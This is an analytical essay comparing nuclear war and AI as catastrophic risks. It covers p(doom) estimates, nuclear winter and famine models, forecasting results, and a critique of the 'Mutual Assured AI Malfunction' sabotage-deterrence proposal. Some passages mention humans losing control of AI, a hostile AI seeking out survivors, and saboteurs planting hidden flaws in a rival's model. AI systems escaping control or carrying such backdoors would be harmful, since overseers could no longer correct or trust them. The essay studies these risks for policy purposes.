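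His point applies more strongly to AI than to nuclear war. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, but historians have studied the Cuban crisis for sixty years, and everyone agrees on what a nuclear explosion is. The AI estimates differ even in what they measure, and many have no date. They also cannot be used directly in the compounding formula, which requires a risk for each year. Much of the feared danger comes from a single transition, the arrival of AI systems that humans cannot control, after which the risk might fall sharply or become impossible to reduce. In that respect, a p(doom) resembles Kennedy's odds for one crisis more than Hellman's yearly rate. Like Kennedy, Amodei is estimating a danger that depends partly on his own decisions.

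There is still a good case for using numbers. Anyone deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile is already acting on some rough probability, and stating it lets others dispute it. Gunitsky does a little of this when he says that even minuscule odds would make the subject worth discussing because the consequences are so large. Numbers also make it possible to measure forecasters' accuracy. Nobody can check a p(doom) of 15 per cent in time to use the result, but forecasters can give odds on nearer events, such as a particular kind of AI incident within a year. Over many such forecasts, one can see whether the events a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Accuracy on near events is only indirect evidence that a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe is reliable, since the skill may not carry over.

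A number can also show what changed someone's mind. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised his estimate from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent in about a year and explained why. At one step, he was encouraged that companies and officials had paid attention to recent loss-of-control incidents, but he still gave them only a 30 per cent chance of fixing the problem. A reader can dispute that step without rejecting the rest. The two decimal places, however, are a fair example of what Gunitsky complains about. If a catastrophe required four things to go wrong, each with a 65 per cent chance given the ones before, its probability would be about 18 per cent. If each chance could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent, the total could be anywhere from 6 to 41 per cent.

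A range that wide is good enough for some decisions. Suppose a safety measure costs a thousandth of the harm a catastrophe would do, and would remove a tenth of the risk. It is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above one per cent, so Musk, Amodei and Hinton should all support it despite their different estimates. If the same measure cost twenty times as much, it would be worth having only above 20 per cent, and Amodei could not decide whether to pay for it from his own range of 10 to 25 per cent.

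## How nuclear winter divides judgements of the harm

The harm a nuclear war would do is as disputed as its likelihood. The explosions alone could kill hundreds of millions of people. Billions more could starve if smoke from burning cities cooled the whole planet, an effect called nuclear winter. Scientists have argued about nuclear winter since the early 1980s. The question matters most to existential-risk researchers, because blast and fallout alone would probably leave most of humanity alive.

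### From burning cities to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, explains how nuclear war could lead to famine. Heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If enough fuel burns close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Soot in the lower atmosphere soon falls or washes out in the rain, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, and sunlight warms the dark particles and lifts them further. The soot blocks sunlight, which quickly cools the land and reduces rainfall, and crops fail, including in countries far from the war. Famine follows if stored food, trade and grain meant for livestock cannot make up the loss.

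In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan modelled wars of several thousand megatons. They found that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, and that as little as 100 megatons exploded over large cities might cause months of frost. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not properly represent the oceans, which hold heat and warm the land. Later studies predicted less extreme cold but, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), still supported the view that a superpower war would be a climatic catastrophe. Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when several of the same scientists began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan.

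The best-known recent estimates of famine come from Lili Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that their six scenarios cooled the surface by between 1 and 16 °C. Four of them show how the harm grows:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons exploded on cities | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
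|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between the United States, its allies, Russia and China. In every case, famine kills many times more people than the weapons do, but the number of famine deaths depends on politics after the war and what the survivors eat. Xia's team assumed that international trade in food would stop and that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock. Under those assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot would lead to 2.5 billion famine deaths. If people instead ate all the livestock grain, wasted nothing and shared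 food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with that much soot, though such cooperation is unlikely.

The largest scenario also assumes a very large war, with more than twice as many warheads as the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest scenario. The National Academies committee thought a state was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

### Why the models disagree

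The main challenge came from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires from the scenario in the first row of the table, a hundred 15-kiloton weapons, instead of assuming how high the soot would rise. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the earlier estimate of 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. However, when they put 5 million tonnes directly into the upper atmosphere, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. The two groups therefore largely agree about how soot in the upper atmosphere would affect the climate, but disagree about how much would get there.

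How much a nuclear war would cool the climate depends heavily on what burns. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Critics of the Los Alamos work objected that its simulated target held too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, gives some support to both sides. It used the same hundred weapons and modelled individual fire plumes. ZME Science reported that, in the simulations, fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect on the climate.

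Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped the dispute. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly warned of severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* adds that six of the nine published papers that estimate the cooling have Toon or Alan Robock, a climatologist at Rutgers University, as an author. But a weapons laboratory might also gain from exaggerating nuclear winter, because fear of it strengthens deterrence. The Livermore result also does not fit the pattern well.

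The National Academies committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models and did not link its war scenarios to particular outcomes. It found the greatest uncertainty at the start of the causal chain, in the fires and their smoke, and at the end, in how societies would respond. It warned that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next, and recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs to find exactly where they diverge. The abstract for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), which Toon gave at Stanford in October, says that no federal agency has started a research programme and that nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

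New work keeps adding possible harms. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports climate modelling by Zhihong Zhuo's team in which a small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* depends less on the soot, since it argues that tightly linked food, power and financial systems could fail far from the explosions even after a limited exchange.

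### The difference between billions dead and everyone dead

Parfit claims that the last one per cent matters most because, if humanity survives, nearly all of its history may still be ahead. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. A war that killed 99 per cent of today's population would leave about 80 million people, more than lived on Earth when farming began. In Ord's version, which the non-profit Globaia retells, civilisation recovers after a dark age lasting centuries. The comparison depends on that recovery, because without it the 99 per cent war would be an existential catastrophe too.

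A longtermist therefore wants to know the probability r that civilisation never recovers. If a war kills five billion people and a permanent collapse would prevent L future lives, the expected loss is 5 billion + r × L. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, an r of one in a million adds ten billion lives to the expected loss, twice the number killed in the war. Anyone who rejects this arithmetic will find the five billion deaths more important.

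Human extinction from nuclear winter looks unlikely even if Xia's team is right about the cooling. In their worst case, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in their calculation would still have food, and Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. An existential catastrophe is more likely to come from a collapse with no recovery, which no climate model can predict.

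For most security scholars, the distinction between a war that kills billions and one that kills everyone changes little. A government deciding whether to attack already expects to lose its cities, its armed forces and perhaps the state itself. Deaths in neutral countries or the loss of future generations would hardly alter its decision, and the same policies prevent both kinds of war.

Nuclear winter could also matter to deterrence. In Brodie's formula, the expected loss from retaliation, q × C, deters an attack if it is greater than the gain, G. Smoke from the victim's cities would add a further loss, W, which the attacker would suffer even if nobody struck back. The condition becomes W + q × C > G, so a large enough W would deter even a state that was certain of destroying every enemy missile. Sagan made this case in the 1980s, and scientists now call the idea "self-assured destruction".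 This deters an attack only if leaders believe in W, and an attacker might keep W small by striking missile silos in open country and avoiding cities. Neither limit justifies ignoring nuclear winter, but *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* summarises a 2024 study in which Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper argue that American security planners ignore it.

### What the estimates imply for spending

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in ten from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. These figures are well known, but they are old and were one philosopher's judgement. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century at 0.005 to 1 per cent and favours about 0.01 per cent, a tenth of Ord's estimate. It also puts the chance of a nuclear war in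 that period at 20 to 50 per cent, which implies that only about one such war in 2,000 to 5,000 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 asked about extinction and about lesser catastrophes separately. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, and 80 subject experts. Their median answers for the period to 2100 were roughly as follows:

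| Cause and group | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2% | 0.4% |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but less likely to kill everyone. A donor who trusted these forecasts and cared mainly about people alive this century might prioritise nuclear war, while a longtermist who trusted them would prioritise AI. The AI experts gave higher estimates, which make AI the greater risk for both outcomes. Ord's estimates put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war, but both groups' estimates put the extinction risk from AI at only about five times that from nuclear war. Better opportunities in nuclear work could make up for that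 smaller difference.

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, but its figures are still used. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission relied on them this October when it named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as the two threats that might cause extinction this century. Some individuals have given much higher estimates. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Hubinger knows the technology closely but, like everyone else, has no record of forecasting such events.

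Effective altruists have generally concluded that nuclear security deserves money, but less urgently than AI. 80,000 Hours ranks it below its highest priorities but recommends it as a career. It estimates that quality-adjusted spending on nuclear security totals about $1 billion a year, of which philanthropists provide only about $30 million.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thinks donors should spend more of their money on limiting the harm after the first nuclear weapon explodes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares most nuclear policy to traffic lights, which prevent crashes, and says the world also needs seatbelts and airbags, such as ways for leaders to communicate during a war, plans for ending it early, and civil defence. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* bases the case for this spending on the claim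 that harm grows faster than the size of the war.

Suppose nine nuclear wars in ten would stay small and kill 50 million people each, while the tenth would grow and kill five billion. The large war accounts for 92 per cent of the expected deaths. Halving the chance that a small war grows would save nearly as many lives, on average, as halving the chance of any war. If few donors fund work to stop small wars growing, an extra dollar may achieve more there than in preventing war. The argument holds even without extinction or a severe nuclear winter, as long as the largest wars are disproportionately bad.

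It does depend on someone being able to stop a nuclear war from growing, and Founders Pledge admits that nobody knows how feasible that is. Leaders who believe they can limit a nuclear war may also be readier to start one. Ruhl insists that he does not want to legitimise nuclear use, but his intention does not remove that risk. Measures such as food reserves, or a way to report an accidental launch, seem less likely to tempt a leader into war than plans for fighting a limited one, so they look like the safer place to begin.

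### Security scholars who study humanity's survival

A few security scholars do study the survival of the species. In 2020, Nathan Sears, a political scientist who worked at the University of Toronto, proposed "existential security" as an alternative to national security that would protect humanity rather than the state. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, he asked why great powers so often fail to act on threats to everyone. He argued that governments can present the same danger either as a threat to humanity, which calls for cooperation, or as a threat from a rival, which calls for more power of their own. When great powers distrust each other, the second framing tends to prevail. Sears thus uses rivalry and fear, which are familiar concepts in security studies, to explain a failure that existential-risk researchers often attribute to short-sightedness.

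In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applies the idea of existential security to nuclear weapons and the American-led alliance system. He argues that deterrence assumes the state will survive while putting that survival at risk, and that existential security probably requires abolishing the weapons. He explains why states keep them through "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A country that sees itself as a nuclear power may resist disarmament even when the weapons endanger it. He recommends "common security", in which rivals seek safety with rather than against each other.

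A core premise of Lewis-Jones's argument is that a severe nuclear winter could cause civilisation to collapse and never recover. This is the least certain step in the argument. His case against deterrence could survive without it, since a large war would destroy the states that fought it regardless of the effect on the climate, but then national security alone would be reason enough to change policy. He accepts that existential security will succeed only if governments come to see it as in their national interest. Sears's work suggests why they usually don't, and Lewis-Jones says more about what great powers should aim for than about how they would achieve it.

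### Objections to the existential framing

Some critics think talk of "humanity" hides who is harmed. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argued in 2020 that writers on the end of the world tend to treat the loss of a Western way of life as the loss of everything, and to overlook peoples whose worlds colonisers have already destroyed. Parfit's comparison can encourage similar neglect, because it makes the deaths of billions look small beside the loss of the future.

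Research on famine is a partial reply, since it shows in detail who would suffer. In one of the wars between India and Pakistan that Xia's team modelled, cooling cut food production by 30 to 86 per cent in nuclear-armed countries further north, but by less than 10 per cent in India and Pakistan. The Lancet commission also takes account of present victims by counting years of healthy life lost, so its list includes both nuclear war and obesity, to which it attributes 23 billion avoidable lost years. But this measure gives no special weight to human extinction.

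Other critics fear that a threat to all of humanity will seem to justify any measure against it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, warned in 2021 that their small and unrepresentative field could support dangerous measures in the name of survival. Philosophers had already considered drastic measures. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell, fearing nuclear war, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In 2019 Bostrom examined whether worldwide surveillance might be needed if a technology ever allowed individuals to destroy civilisation.

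Defenders of existential framing can answer that governments already use national security to justify extreme measures, including the threat to burn cities full of civilians, and that Lewis-Jones invokes humanity to argue against that threat. This shows that existential framing need not lead to coercion, but it does not show what would restrain a government that used the framing to justify coercion. Cremer and Kemp propose more democratic control over how societies judge and manage such risks, which would help whether a government claimed an emergency in the name of national security or of humanity.

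### Whether the severity carries over to AI

Nuclear harm has a known physical cause. Scientists dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere, but they agree on what they would need to measure, and experiments on burning buildings could narrow the range of estimates. Researchers describe several separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and no single measurement would resolve the uncertainty about all of them: people might use AI to build biological weapons, states might fight over it, or humans might lose control of the systems.

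The case that AI is dangerous is harder to refute because it rests on several mechanisms. If soot does not rise high enough, most of the existential risk from nuclear war disappears, whereas showing that AI gives little help to bioweapon makers would not weaken the argument about loss of control. But most of these mechanisms assume that AI systems will become far more capable and that safeguards will fail to keep up, so if either assumption is wrong, several arguments would weaken at once.

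AI might also be worse than nuclear war in one respect, because a hostile system, or a person using AI to design pathogens, might seek out survivors, which soot cannot do. The 2022 forecasts show a similar difference. Dividing the superforecasters' chance of extinction by their chance of a catastrophe suggests that about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would kill everyone, compared with nearly one AI catastrophe in five. The experts' answers suggest about one in fifteen for nuclear catastrophes and one in four for AI. These ratios are rough, and nobody can check them, but they explain why a longtermist may rank AI as the greater risk even while expecting nuclear war to kill more people.

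Deterrence requires less evidence than longtermism does, because leaders need only expect unacceptable harm, not extinction. Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave every government that expectation, so deterrence did not depend on settling whether nuclear war would cause nuclear winter. No AI system has caused a comparable catastrophe. A government can therefore sincerely believe that its own superintelligence project is safe, or that a rival's is harmless, whereas no government could believe that a nuclear attack on its cities would be harmless.

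## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to deter superintelligence projects

In March 2025, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that states could deter superintelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. It named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper also recommends keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and staying competitive with other countries, but most of the debate has been about the threat of sabotage.

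### Why states might sabotage each other's projects

The argument is that a state would be in danger if a rival got far enough ahead to build a superintelligence, whether or not the rival could control it. With control, the rival could design one new weapon after another, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. If it lost control, the superintelligence would endanger every country, including the rival's own allies. Other states would therefore have reason to act before finding out which would happen. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises of peaceful use would not help, since an American promise would not reassure Russia.

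This approach could deter a racing state that can't be persuaded its own AI system is dangerous, because the saboteur only has to convince it that its project will fail.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then grow into an overwhelming one. They propose that rivals respond with an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and continues through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and power supplies. At the top are attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with milder measures gives the target state a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether those measures are enough.

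The proposal is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the original paper argued both that MAIM is the default state of affairs and that governments should make it more stable. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote more tentatively that states "may soon enter" such a dynamic. Hendrycks and Khoja support the prediction by pointing out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

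To make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction more stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments discuss red lines with each other, agree on inspections, and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

### The conditions compared with mutual assured destruction

Critics soon checked the proposal against the conditions that make deterrence work. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used seven conditions drawn from the general literature on deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, listed seven features of mutual assured destruction and found that none of them clearly holds for MAIM. The main differences are these:

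| Condition | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| A visible red line | A nuclear attack is a distinct event | AI takes over AI research by degrees |
| Detection | The victim can see missiles coming | Outsiders can see data centres, but have trouble judging what the models can do |
| Reliable means | Enough warheads survive and reach their targets | Sabotage may only delay the project |
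| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Covert sabotage may stay anonymous |
| A credible threat | The victim has already suffered the worst | The saboteur still has everything to lose |
| An unbearable cost | The attacker loses its cities | The racing state loses a project |

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects the resulting cycle of self-improvement to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis objects that a state could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a state that forbade automated AI research would have to restrict automated programming too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. The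 gradual approach Abecassis describes may already have begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably visible in the work coding agents now do for AI developers.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But a cyberattack that brought down the power grid would be unmistakably hostile, whereas companies do AI research every day. When the forbidden activity is an extension of ordinary business, a cautious government cannot easily tell how to avoid crossing the line. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a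 threshold as loose as "AGI" would not work, and expect continuing talks between governments to make the lines clearer.

The proposal also relies on the threat of sabotage to win inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to monitor a line and cannot credibly threaten to enforce a line it cannot monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with espionage and add inspections later. That seems a plausible start, given the poor laboratory security they describe. But even spies who copied every file in a laboratory could misjudge how dangerous its next model would be, just as the developers might.

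#### Whether sabotage would work

Developers watch a training run closely, and if someone corrupts it they can go back to the last good version. Software that destroys hardware can also have limited effect. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In exercises that Abecassis took part in, players acting as the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. He admits that this is a small sample, and the outcome of such games depends heavily on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

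Physical attacks would do more damage, but they would need to hit many targets. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney gives reasons to expect more from sabotage. Compute is still concentrated in a few places, and a rival could catch up while it was being rebuilt or hardened. A saboteur might also insert a hidden flaw into a model, or merely claim to have, and the government that owned the model might then not dare to use it for military purposes. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article also counted stealing a model as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two sides.

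#### Attribution and the Iranian precedent

Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither a second strike nor attribution. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible.

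They are right that the threat is closer to deterrence by denial. Anonymity also protects the saboteur from reprisals, which makes the threat easier to believe. But it undermines the escalation ladder, whose lower rungs are supposed to warn the racing state that it has gone too far. The state receives no warning if its engineers mistake sabotage for a hardware fault, and even if they recognise it, their government still needs to know whose demands to meet.

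Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent fits MAIM's aim better than the Cold War does, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States could each retaliate with far greater force than Iran could.

### The arithmetic of racing and sabotage

In a simple model, the threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if sabotage is likely enough to end the project. Suppose that completing the project is worth G to the state, and that sabotage ends it with probability d, in which case the state loses C. The expected value of racing is (1 − d) × G − d × C, which is negative only if d is greater than G ÷ (G + C). If G is 100 and C is 10, d must exceed about 91 per cent to deter the state.

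The threat is even weaker if C is smaller than it looks. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, points out that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged. On that view, C includes only the damage beyond the loss of the project. As C approaches zero, the required d approaches 100 per cent, because the racing state has almost nothing to lose by trying.

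A saboteur could make C larger by attacking other targets. A 50 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter if C were 100, and a 10 per cent chance if C were 900. Abecassis therefore expects that MAIM would have to rely on punishment as well as denial, and that this would make the risk of war much higher.

An attack may also fail. If an attack on the racing state is certain but stops the project only with probability s, the expected value of racing is (1 − s) × G − C. With the original numbers, that is positive when s is below 90 per cent, so racing would still be worthwhile if the attack had a four-in-five chance of stopping the project.

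Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The threat could steer developers away from the riskiest methods and make them divert money from research to protection. If developers hardened their projects and refused all talks, other governments would learn something about their intentions. This argument is more modest than the claim that MAIM would deter a determined state, and easier to defend.

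The formula also leaves out the danger to the racing state itself. Suppose there is a chance m that it loses control of its superintelligence and suffers a loss of 500. With m at 10 per cent, the expected value of finishing the project falls from 100 to 40, and the required d falls to 80 per cent. Once m is above one in six, finishing the project is worse than not starting, and the state needs no threat to deter it. A government that believed m was high would therefore be easier to restrain than one that feared only its rivals. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends game-theory models of the race to include such risks and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

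#### The saboteur's own fear

A state considering sabotage must also weigh the risk of retaliation. Let H be the harm it expects from a rival's success, s the chance that sabotage prevents that harm, r the chance of retaliation, and R the harm retaliation would cause. Sabotage is worthwhile only if s × H is greater than r × R. Wildeford and Delaney consider retaliation the biggest problem with the threat of sabotage, because the racing state can threaten to retaliate and so deter the saboteur. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

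Suppose H is 100. A missile strike with an 80 per cent chance of working is then worth 80 to the saboteur. If nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 2,000, the saboteur should strike only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 4 per cent. Covert sabotage with a 20 per cent chance of working, where a reprisal would mean a loss of 40, is worth trying if the chance of reprisal is below 50 per cent. If the saboteur thinks the rival's project had only an even chance of leading to dominance, the limit for the missile strike falls to 2 per cent.

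The numbers are invented, but states are probably more willing in general to use the methods that are less likely to work. A threat to strike data centres would be frightening but hard to believe, while covert sabotage would be a believable threat that might not frighten a rival enough to deter it. Repeated sabotage attempts could make success more likely. Eleven covert attempts, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of ending the project, would together have a 91 per cent chance of ending it. In practice, the defenders would learn from each attempt, and each would add to the risk of exposure.

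### Whether the threat would make war more likely

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM makes a first strike the official response to a rival's progress. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could also use it to block their attack. Each side would therefore have reasons to hurry, to hide its work, and to strike early. In their earlier commentary, Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

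Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack anyway, so having agreed red lines and an escalation ladder is better than having neither. This answers the complaint about misjudgement well. It is less convincing on vulnerability, because the proposal asks governments to leave their AI projects exposed, which they might not otherwise do.

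According to nuclear theory, the balance between rivals is more stable when their cities are exposed to attack and less stable when their missiles are. A data centre resembles a city in that its owner would hate to lose it, and a missile in that it is the source of the danger a rival wants to remove. An exposed data centre might therefore make its owner more cautious and the rival more aggressive.

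Scholars also dispute who the aggressor would be. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, which they say a rival could treat as an act of war. They call sabotage preemption. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, defines preemption as striking just before an adversary does, and prevention as fighting now because a state expects to be worse off later. Preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. By these definitions, an attack on a training run is preventive, because the people training the model have not prepared an attack on anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a government could not easily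 tell from outside whether a data centre was being used to pursue military dominance or to develop better medicines.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may affect the risk of preventive attack more than AI's actual capabilities do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive attack more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarized the paper as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. According to the newsletter, this gives advisers an awkward choice, because warning leaders about how powerful AI could become may increase the temptation to attack, but saying little leaves them unprepared.

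The attacker might also be the state that is ahead. Mueller cites Burdette and Demelash for the possibility that a state with AGI would attack others to keep its lead. MAIM offers little protection against that, because by then the threatened sabotage has failed.

### Whether states already behave this way

Delaney split the prediction into three claims and estimated the probability of each. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that it would respond with sabotage that set American AI back by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would give way rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. Raising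 each figure by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent.

His estimate includes delays as short as six months, so the chance that MAIM prevents superintelligence for many years must be lower. He also notes that the claims affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

Governments have so far shown little public sign of following the logic of MAIM. Abecassis asked in 2025 why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Most reports Mazarr had seen suggested that Chinese experts viewed the competition as gradual and cared as much about using AI widely as about having the best model. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The lack of visible sabotage is weak evidence, because successful covert sabotage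 would leave no public trace.

Mueller suggests that China might also do better to let American companies go first, steal what they learn, and put the technology to use faster, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Wildeford and Delaney similarly wrote that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal a model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that a short lead in time can still be a large lead in capability if progress speeds up. If AI research became four times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth two years of progress at the old pace.

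Much of Mazarr's case depends on the opposite expectation, that superintelligence will come through many small steps and arrive unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give one side absolute power. He concedes that a clear threshold would change his assessment, and that leaders might act rashly if they merely believed there was one.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. That label fits the proposed talks and inspections but not the threat of sabotage, which one state can make without its rival's cooperation.

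### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller considers how a state could develop AGI without being attacked. He groups the state's options under three headings: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

Protection, or denial, means making an attack likely to fail, for example by hiding data centres, hardening them, defending them actively or building spare ones. The state pays for most of this in advance, whether or not an attack comes, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works badly when the attacker would lose little by failing. A government will not risk an invasion that has a 5 per cent chance of success, but it might try a cyberattack with the same odds. Mueller also counts striking the adversary's means of attack as denial, although that could start the war it was meant to avoid.

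Threats of retaliation cost less but are harder to believe. Threatening to retaliate in kind would not deter a state that was losing the race, since that state would gladly give up its own AI projects to destroy the leader's. Mueller and his colleagues have compared this to trading a rook for a queen. The leader must therefore threaten harm beyond its rival's AI projects, but the further the threat goes, the more the rival may doubt that the leader would carry it out. Mueller thinks existing nuclear and conventional forces probably discourage large attacks on American or Chinese infrastructure, but not small or deniable ones.

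A government that wants to prevent sabotage can make its threat to retaliate more believable by placing data centres near cities, where an attack would kill civilians and make escalation more likely. MAIM works only if sabotage remains an option, so Delaney recommends remote sites, which a saboteur could hit with fewer deaths and less risk of war.

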